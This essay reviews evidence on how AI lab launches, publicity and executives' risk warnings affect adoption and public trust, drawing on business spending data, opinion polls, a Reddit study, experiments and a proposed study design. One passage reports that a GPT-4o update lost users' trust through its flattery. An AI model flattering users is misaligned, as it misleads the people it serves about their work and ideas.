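These experiments don't directly test a lab's own launches. A television is useful without AI, so the AI label may sound like a gimmick or one more thing that can break, but someone choosing between ChatGPT and Claude wants AI and will find the label on both. The experiments also changed two words in a description, whereas a launch changes how many people hear about a product. They measured what people said they would buy, while most people can try a chatbot free before deciding. The findings matter more to the labs' business customers, such as a bank deciding whether to advertise that its new assistant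 runs on a famous model.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) compared countries and ran several studies of individuals. They found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. These people were more likely to find AI magical, especially when it did something that seems to require human qualities, but they didn't think it was more capable or more ethical than people who knew more about it did.

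The two findings are compatible, because the first concerns the average effect of a label and the second differences between people. If the second holds for product launches, a spectacular demonstration will appeal most to the people who are least able to tell whether it is exaggerated. Such a demonstration may work less well on business customers, since the engineers who often choose a company's AI tools know more about the subject than most people.

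### Other explanations for growth

Capability is the strongest competing explanation. Ramp noted that business adoption rose quickly in 2025 while models were improving a great deal, then flattened in November as the effect of the latest advances faded. On OpenRouter, the groups of users who stayed longest had also started with models that were among the most capable at release.

But benchmark scores can't fully explain which models people choose. Fradkin found that people used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million input tokens instead of $1.25 and, without extended reasoning, scored 60.4% on a coding test against Gemini's 72.9%. This was partly because Google limited use of the early version of its model. A year later, Kharazian found a similar pattern in Ramp's data. He considered OpenAI's coding tool roughly as good as Anthropic's and cheaper, yet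 Anthropic was growing so fast that it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted to buy. Either Claude was better in ways that benchmarks miss, or its reputation was helping to sell it.

Price seems to affect a customer's choice of model more than its choice of company. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 about six months later. Some businesses had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff. The cheaper models mostly came from the same American labs. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that only 5.8% of businesses that buy AI used the platforms that offer Chinese and other downloadable models, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

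Free access can attract many users without any change in the model. Aubakirova and colleagues found that people used xAI's models on OpenRouter almost entirely for programming until late November 2025, when use suddenly became much more varied. At about that time, some consumer apps had begun offering an xAI model for free.

Google benefits most from distribution. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine, phones and office software, so many of them try it without reading a launch post. Investors can also help a product spread. In March 2026, 80% of the businesses in Ramp's data with venture capital backing paid for AI, compared with 45% of those without venture or private equity investors. Kharazian thinks one reason is that venture capital firms arrange deals for all the companies they invest in and expect them to use the latest tools.

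News events are the hardest to separate from publicity, because they give a lab publicity it didn't plan. Anthropic's two best months, February and March 2026, came around the time of a public backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the US Defense Department. The department also labeled Anthropic a security risk, but adoption of Claude still sped up. Kharazian suggested, half seriously, that Claude had become "cool," and noted that the singer Katy Perry had announced she was switching to it. The dispute may well have helped, but it can't have started the rise, because Anthropic's share had already grown by 2.8 points in January.

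The launches that gained the most users, ChatGPT and Google's image editor, let people try something obviously new immediately and for free. Mythos Preview was also new, but hardly anyone could use it, and Fable 5 was available but expensive. Publicity probably helps a lab most when people can try the product the same day. There is much less evidence that publicity keeps customers, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both attracted attention and then lost their users.

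## How launches and warnings affect public trust

People often use products they don't trust. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 35% of the people who viewed AI unfavorably said they used it anyway. Customer numbers therefore can't show how launches affect trust. Polls measure trust more directly, but some cover AI in general, some the companies that make it, and some the people who run those companies. The answers can differ a lot, because someone may find a chatbot useful and still think its maker is greedy.

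The table shows the three separately. It combines Navigator's results with surveys from Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026) and the polling company Morning Consult (Laughlin, *The AI Trust Report*, 2026). A net figure is the positive share minus the negative share.

| Subject | Source | Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37%, November 2021 | 52%, June 2026 |
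| AI | Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31%, 2025 | 39%, May 2026 |
| AI | Navigator Research | Net favorability | −9, September 2026 | +1, October 2026 |
| Companies | Gallup | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31%, 2025 | 27%, May 2026 |
| Companies | Laughlin | Average net trust in ten AI brands | +12.1, October 2025 | +8.5, April 2026 |
| Leaders | Navigator Research | Net favorability of Sam Altman | – | −9, October 2026 |
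| Leaders | Navigator Research | Net favorability of Dario Amodei | – | −6, October 2026 |

### Attitudes to AI itself

Nearly all of the increase between Pew's two figures came in a single jump within nine months of ChatGPT's launch. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in 2025. The share has barely changed since August 2023, despite dozens of launches, both publicized and quiet.

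Those nine months included the modest launch of ChatGPT and the much more publicized launch of GPT-4. They also included a one-sentence statement in May 2023, signed by Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's numbers can't separate the effects of these events from one another, or from the effect of people trying a chatbot for the first time.

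In Gallup's polling, the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Young adults were the main exception. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

The wording of the question strongly affects these results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared surveys from five pollsters that recruit people at random. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but many people chose a middle answer when they could. In Gallup's survey, 52% chose the middle answer, 39% said more harm than good, and 9% said more good than harm. In a Quinnipiac University poll, where nearly everyone took a side, 55% were negative and 34% were positive.

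Among people who took a side, 81% were negative in Gallup's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's. The two polls differ in other ways, including their exact questions, but many people in the middle seem to lean positive when they have to choose. Pew found more than five concerned people for each excited one, which probably makes opinion look more lopsided than it is.

Poll results on catastrophe vary even more. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In May 2026, when Morning Consult showed people a list of criticisms of AI companies, only 20% agreed that the companies' products posed a real risk of ending human civilization. People need much less conviction to say they are "somewhat concerned" than to pick the end of civilization from a list. The warnings of summer 2026 can't explain the difference,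 because YouGov had already found 77% concerned about a threat to humanity in December 2025.

The same is true of questions about trust. The same December survey found that 41% of Americans distrusted AI, while in February YouGov (2026) found that 58% trusted it "not much" or "not at all." These figures are not evidence that distrust rose 17 points in two months.

### The October rebound

Navigator's polls are the best evidence against a steady decline. Between September and October 2026, favorable views rose from 42% to 46% and unfavorable views fell from 51% to 45%, a ten-point rise in net favorability. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could easily produce a swing of up to eight or nine points, so some of the rise is probably real, but perhaps not all of it. Navigator isn't one of Roser's five pollsters.

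AI's popularity rose a few weeks after several AI leaders had warned about its dangers and called for slower development. If Navigator's September survey followed those warnings, any harm to AI's popularity had faded within a month, and if it came before them, AI became more popular after the warnings. Either way, the results don't fit the idea that warnings do lasting damage, though other news could have hidden an effect. In the meantime, President Trump had held a summit with technology companies, and AI's net favorability among Republicans rose by 16 points.

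British polling is gloomier. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the same month, after a week of warnings about AI risk. But people can worry about a technology without distrusting those who warn about it, and if the danger is real, a warning that makes people more worried has succeeded.

Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. Between April 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes the GPT-5 launch, ChatGPT's net trust fell by 1.4 points in the United States and 3.1 in Canada, but rose by 4.6 in Britain, 9.9 in India and 11 in Indonesia. OpenAI launched largely the same products everywhere, so its launches can't be the whole reason for the American decline. Media coverage and worries about jobs differ between countries, though.

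### Companies and their leaders

In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Gallup found that the share trusting businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among people under 30. The overall share was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

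People seem to trust AI products more than the companies behind them. In Morning Consult's data, ChatGPT's net trust in the United States was +18, while OpenAI's was about +9. A lab that measures its reputation by asking about its chatbot will therefore overestimate how much people trust the company.

Morning Consult's yearly changes in trust don clearly favor either loud or quiet releases. Gemini gained 6 points and Anthropic 1.4, while OpenAI lost 2.2 and Elon Musk's xAI lost 5.5. Google had released Gemini models in almost every possible way over that year, including a secret test and a silent update, so its gain can't be credited to any one style. The average for the ten brands kept rising until October 2025, two months after the GPT-5 launch, so the backlash from ChatGPT subscribers evidently did little harm to trust in the industry as a whole.

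Laughlin links the later decline to news about layoffs, mental health incidents and deepfakes. This is plausible, but the only evidence is that the decline and the news came at about the same time.

When AI companies lose trust, doubts about their honesty are a large part of the reason. Only 13% of Americans told Morning Consult that the companies were upfront about the limits and risks of their products, and 12% found their leaders generally credible. In YouGov interviews conducted by an AI, 32% of people brought up corporate responsibility, mostly to criticize it. One theme was that companies should explain clearly what their products can and can't do.

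Some polls show stronger feeling against AI companies. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 65% of people viewed AI companies unfavorably in July and 23% favorably. The poll covered only closely contested congressional districts, so these aren't national figures. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reports that three in five people in Britain said they weren't fans of the AI giants. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

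Most Americans don't know who runs the labs. In Navigator's October survey, 65% were unfamiliar with Altman and 83% with Amodei. Of everyone asked, 22% disliked Altman and 12% disliked Amodei. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a much harsher result from a CNBC poll of adults under 35, in which 69% said they didn't trust Altman to act responsibly on AI. The respondents were younger, but the question also matters, because people who have never heard of Altman can reasonably say they don't trust him even though they have no opinion of him to report as dislike.

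### What the Harris reputation scores show

The best-known comparison of company reputations is the Axios Harris Poll 100. The Harris Poll (2026) first asked 6,226 Americans to name the companies with the best and worst reputations, and used their answers to list the 100 most visible. It then asked 18,523 people to each rate two companies they knew on six aspects of reputation. Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to Axios (2026).

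OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's party gap was 1 point. About 325 people rated each company, so perhaps only 130 or so came from each party. If individual ratings typically vary by 18 points, the margin of error for a party gap is a little over 4 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap is too large to be chance, but Anthropic's true gap could easily be 5 points.

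Harris collected the ratings for the ranking between February 13 and March 3, 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so the poll can't measure the effect of that announcement or of anything Anthropic did later. News outlets covered the ranking in May, when Mythos Preview was still much discussed, and a reader could have mistaken Anthropic's high rank for approval of the launch.

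Anthropic has no earlier score for comparison because the poll first included it in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Early that year, the company was in a public dispute with the Trump administration after refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Many people may have admired it for risking government business, but a single score can't show whether its reputation rose.

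Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also depends on whom the pollster asks. Harris asks only people who say they know a company, while Morning Consult asks everybody. In Morning Consult's poll, 73% had no opinion of Anthropic, compared with 44% for OpenAI, and net trust was almost identical, at about +8 for Anthropic and +9 for OpenAI. Among people with an opinion, Anthropic had a modest lead, with about 65% trusting it compared with about 58% for OpenAI.

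People who have heard of Anthropic aren't typical of the country. Researchers at Caltech found that men were about 12 percentage points more likely than women to have heard of it, and that awareness of AI companies also differed by party. Harris weights each company's raters to match the population, which corrects for the larger share of men but not for the raters' interest in AI. As more people hear of Anthropic, its Harris score could fall even if nobody changes their mind.

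The growing partisan gap in views of OpenAI probably has more to do with politics than with launches. Harris found similar shifts for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X, which release models differently from OpenAI or don't release them at all. In Morning Consult's data, Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18, even though people in both parties saw the same launches.

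### What Reddit users gave as their reasons

Polls rarely ask people why they trust AI. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) looked for reasons in 230,576 posts from 39 Reddit forums, written from November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, to June 2025. The researchers paid people to label 2,690 of the posts, with five people judging each one, and kept the 2,227 on which at least three agreed. They tested several language models against these labels and used one of the most accurate, GPT-5.1, to label the full collection.

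About 31% of the posts expressed trust in generative AI, 26% distrust and 1% both. The other 41% expressed neither, often because they only passed on news. Posts expressing trust slightly outnumbered those expressing distrust for most of the period.

The number of posts jumped around major releases. Trust rose in mid-2023, after GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 came out, and distrust spiked in late 2023, around OpenAI's developer conference on November 6. But OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, which set off five days of chaos at the company. Because the study counted posts by month, it's unclear whether people were reacting to the conference, the firing or something else.

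People most often gave their own experience of using AI as the reason they trusted or distrusted it. They cited news reports, expert opinion and the company's reputation far less often, though they mentioned companies more to explain distrust than trust. In a typical distrustful post, the writer complained that GPT-4 had stopped following instructions.

About 95% of the posts expressing trust referred to the AI's competence, or how well it worked, while only about 11% referred to its integrity. The 11% figure is uncertain because the language models were bad at recognizing posts about integrity, and the human labelers often disagreed about them.

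If people do judge AI mainly by using it, a launch announcement matters less than whether the model works well in the following weeks. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits this, since its flattery lost people's trust even though OpenAI had hardly announced it. But the reasons people give for distrusting a model aren't always the real ones. Someone who has read that a new model is disappointing may notice more of its mistakes, then sincerely give those mistakes as the reason for their distrust.

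The labels are uncertain, because agreement between the human labelers was only moderate (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Oddly, distrust led by 44% to 36% in the posts that people labeled, but trust led by 31% to 26% in the full collection. GPT-5.1's errors don't explain this difference, since in testing it found distrustful posts more reliably than trusting ones. The labeled sample was probably not typical of the whole, and the small lead for trust may not mean much.

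The study covered only English posts on Reddit, whose users are younger and more interested in technology than most people. It measured trust in AI systems rather than in their developers, and ended before GPT-5 was released. Most importantly, it followed forums instead of individuals. A big release brings new people to a forum, so the trust expressed there can change without anyone changing their mind.

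### An experiment with AI news

Unlike polls and Reddit posts, a randomized experiment can show what causes trust to change. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports one run in March and April 2024 with 1,491 members of a panel that represents US adults. Nikolova and Angrisani randomly assigned 744 of them to read three short news excerpts about AI and 747 to read three about other science. After each excerpt, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the innovation or advance it described.

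The differences are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers usually vary. The last column roughly converts them into the chance that a randomly chosen AI reader would be less trusting than a randomly chosen science reader, assuming the answers follow a bell curve.

| Field | AI excerpt | Other science excerpt | Difference in trust | AI reader less trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
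| Linguistics | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language from rhythm | −0.75 | 72% |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 | 56% |
| Dating | Companion chatbots such as Replika | Brain chemistry in romantic love | −1.22 | 87% |

People trusted the AI advance less in every field, and their prior knowledge of AI or science made no difference. But the paired excerpts also differ in ways other than whether they involve AI. The dating pair compares a product that some people find creepy with a discovery about hormones. Another excerpt reports that babies notice rhythm, a finding nobody has to decide whether to rely on. The two medical excerpts are the most alike, since both describe a new way of fighting cancer, and they produced by far the smallest gap in trust. That gap is probably the fairest estimate of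 how much AI itself lowers trust.

Even the medical result came almost entirely from women, who trusted the AI advance about 0.35 standard deviations less than the other one. Among men the difference was only 0.03.

The researchers also asked about fear, excitement, benefit to society and how well people understood the advance. Fear mattered most in linguistics, lack of excitement in medicine and lack of perceived benefit in dating. Understanding accounted for about 15% of the four factors' combined effect in linguistics and dating, and almost none of it in medicine. Labs are usually advised to explain the technology better, but these results suggest that explanation alone won't achieve much. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a summary of the study, suggests that transparency and realistic expectations could help, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

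The experiment also did not compare hype with restraint. Everyone in the AI group read the same three excerpts from news or science websites. Nobody read a lab's announcement or said whether they thought a developer was honest. The experiment did not measure trust before the reading, so the results show that people trusted AI advances less than other advances, but not that reading about AI reduced their trust in it.

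A few other experiments come closer to the question but don't answer it. Cicek and colleagues found that adding the words "artificial intelligence" to product descriptions made people less willing to buy, but they didn't test different styles of launch. In 2025 experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophic AI risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask whether readers trusted the labs more or less.

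In 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people considered a company more credible if it revealed its own crisis before anyone else did. A lab that discloses a failure might benefit in the same way. It is less clear that a lab would gain credibility by warning about a future danger, especially if it sells the product it says is dangerous.

### Do leaders' warnings cause the distrust?

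AI executives have warned that the technology they sell could cause job losses, cyberattacks and extinction. Some critics call these warnings promotion, as Altman did when he complained about "fear-based marketing". Others think the warnings hurt the industry. Axios wrote alongside the Harris results that executives' predictions of job losses were adding to Americans' apprehension.

These two criticisms, that warnings sell AI and that they put people off, are almost opposites. But both can be right if warnings make a lab look more competent and less well-intentioned.

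In August 2026, Amodei replied that the cause was an older crisis of trust, not the warnings, and that marketing could not repair it.

Public opinion of technology companies was worsening years before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who thought these companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019. Distrust also extends well beyond AI companies. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies got a net score of −14, which was better than large technology companies (−18), news organizations (−22) or the federal government (−28).

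There is also little sign that the public thinks AI companies warn too much. In the same survey, 33% said the companies dismissed or played down legitimate concerns about risk. The survey didn't list the opposite complaint, that companies exaggerate the risks, so it can't show how many people would have agreed with it.

Amodei's explanation accounts for the low level of trust better than for recent changes in it. A crisis that began before 2019 doesn't explain why the share of young adults who trust businesses with AI fell by a third between 2025 and 2026. Warnings about jobs are a plausible cause. Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% over the same period.

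Even so, many young people were looking for work, so they could learn about the job market from experience as well as from executives. YouGov's results also don't show fear rising steadily. In February 2026, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a share not significantly different from the previous September's.

Anthropic's poll results are some evidence against the idea that warnings ruin a company's reputation. It has warned about AI more persistently than its main rivals, yet it ranked far above OpenAI in the Harris poll and gained a little trust in Morning Consult's. But Anthropic differs from OpenAI in its products, customers and relations with the government, and most Americans have no opinion of it. Its reputation among people who follow AI might reflect its warnings, its refusal to lift its safeguards or just the quality of its coding tool.

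It is also possible that Anthropic gets credit for its warnings while they lower trust in the whole industry. A person who hears that AI will destroy half of all office jobs may become more hostile to every AI company without remembering who said it. Since 83% of Americans don't know who Amodei is, many of them have probably heard his predictions without knowing they were his. Comparing trust in Anthropic with trust in OpenAI would miss this effect, because both would fall.

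Amodei is probably right that better marketing wouldn't restore trust, but the available evidence doesn't rule out that warnings have reduced it somewhat.

### An experiment that could settle more of it

Researchers could directly test how release style affects trust by describing the same model differently to different people. They would need a real model that participants could use, from a developer so little known that few participants would already have strong opinions about it. The developer would have to agree beforehand to let the researchers publish any result.

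Every participant would get the same facts: test scores, price, known faults and one worrying safety finding. The researchers would randomly vary two things.

- **Tone.** A third of the participants read a plain announcement. A third read a promotional one, with superlatives and hints of a breakthrough. The rest read an alarmed one, which opens with the safety finding and warns about where such models could lead.
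- **Access.** Half of each group can use the model at once. The other half learn that access will open in two weeks, after more testing. The developer must actually do that testing, or the announcement would be a lie.

This makes six groups. A seventh would read nothing about the model, which would reveal any change in opinion that came from the news.

Participants would answer separate questions about the developer's competence, such as whether it can keep its models under control, and its honesty, such as whether it would tell the public about a serious fault. They would answer before reading, straight after reading and again after two weeks of using the model. The groups that have to wait would also answer just before they get access, to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of use.

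The researchers should also measure behavior, because people may say they distrust a model and rely on it anyway. Participants could earn money for each question they answer correctly. They would see the model's answer and either accept it or give up part of the payment to check it. Some of the questions would be ones the model is known to get wrong, so the results would show whether an announcement led people to rely on the model too much or too little.

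The competing views of warnings predict different results:

| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Warnings are promotion | The alarmed announcement raises ratings of competence above the plain one, although the facts are identical |
| Warnings are self-inflicted harm | The alarmed announcement lowers ratings of honesty, or makes people less willing to use the model |
| An older crisis of trust is to blame | Tone makes little difference, and people's earlier trust in companies predicts most of their answers |
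| Experience outweighs publicity | Tone matters straight after reading, but the groups' ratings converge after two weeks of use |

The researchers would find it hardest to detect whether access changes the influence of tone. For example, promotional language might do less damage when people can check it immediately. The researchers would need about 780 people in each of the six groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is slightly less than the medical result in the AI-news experiment. Taking each person's first answers into account could reduce this to about 500 per group, if those answers predict the later ones fairly well. If a quarter of participants drop out, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,000 people to keep 3,000 across the six groups, and more for the seventh group.

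The researchers could add a final stage in which they tell all participants about the same real fault, found during the trial. A promotional launch may not reduce trust while the model works, but it may reduce trust a great deal once something goes wrong, and a study that ends after two good weeks would not detect that.

Even this design would test only one announcement from an unfamiliar company. It couldn't reproduce years of launches by OpenAI or Anthropic. Its participants would also read the whole announcement, while most people see only a headline. A large lab could get closer to normal conditions by randomly varying the launch emails it sends to its users, then letting outside researchers survey those users.
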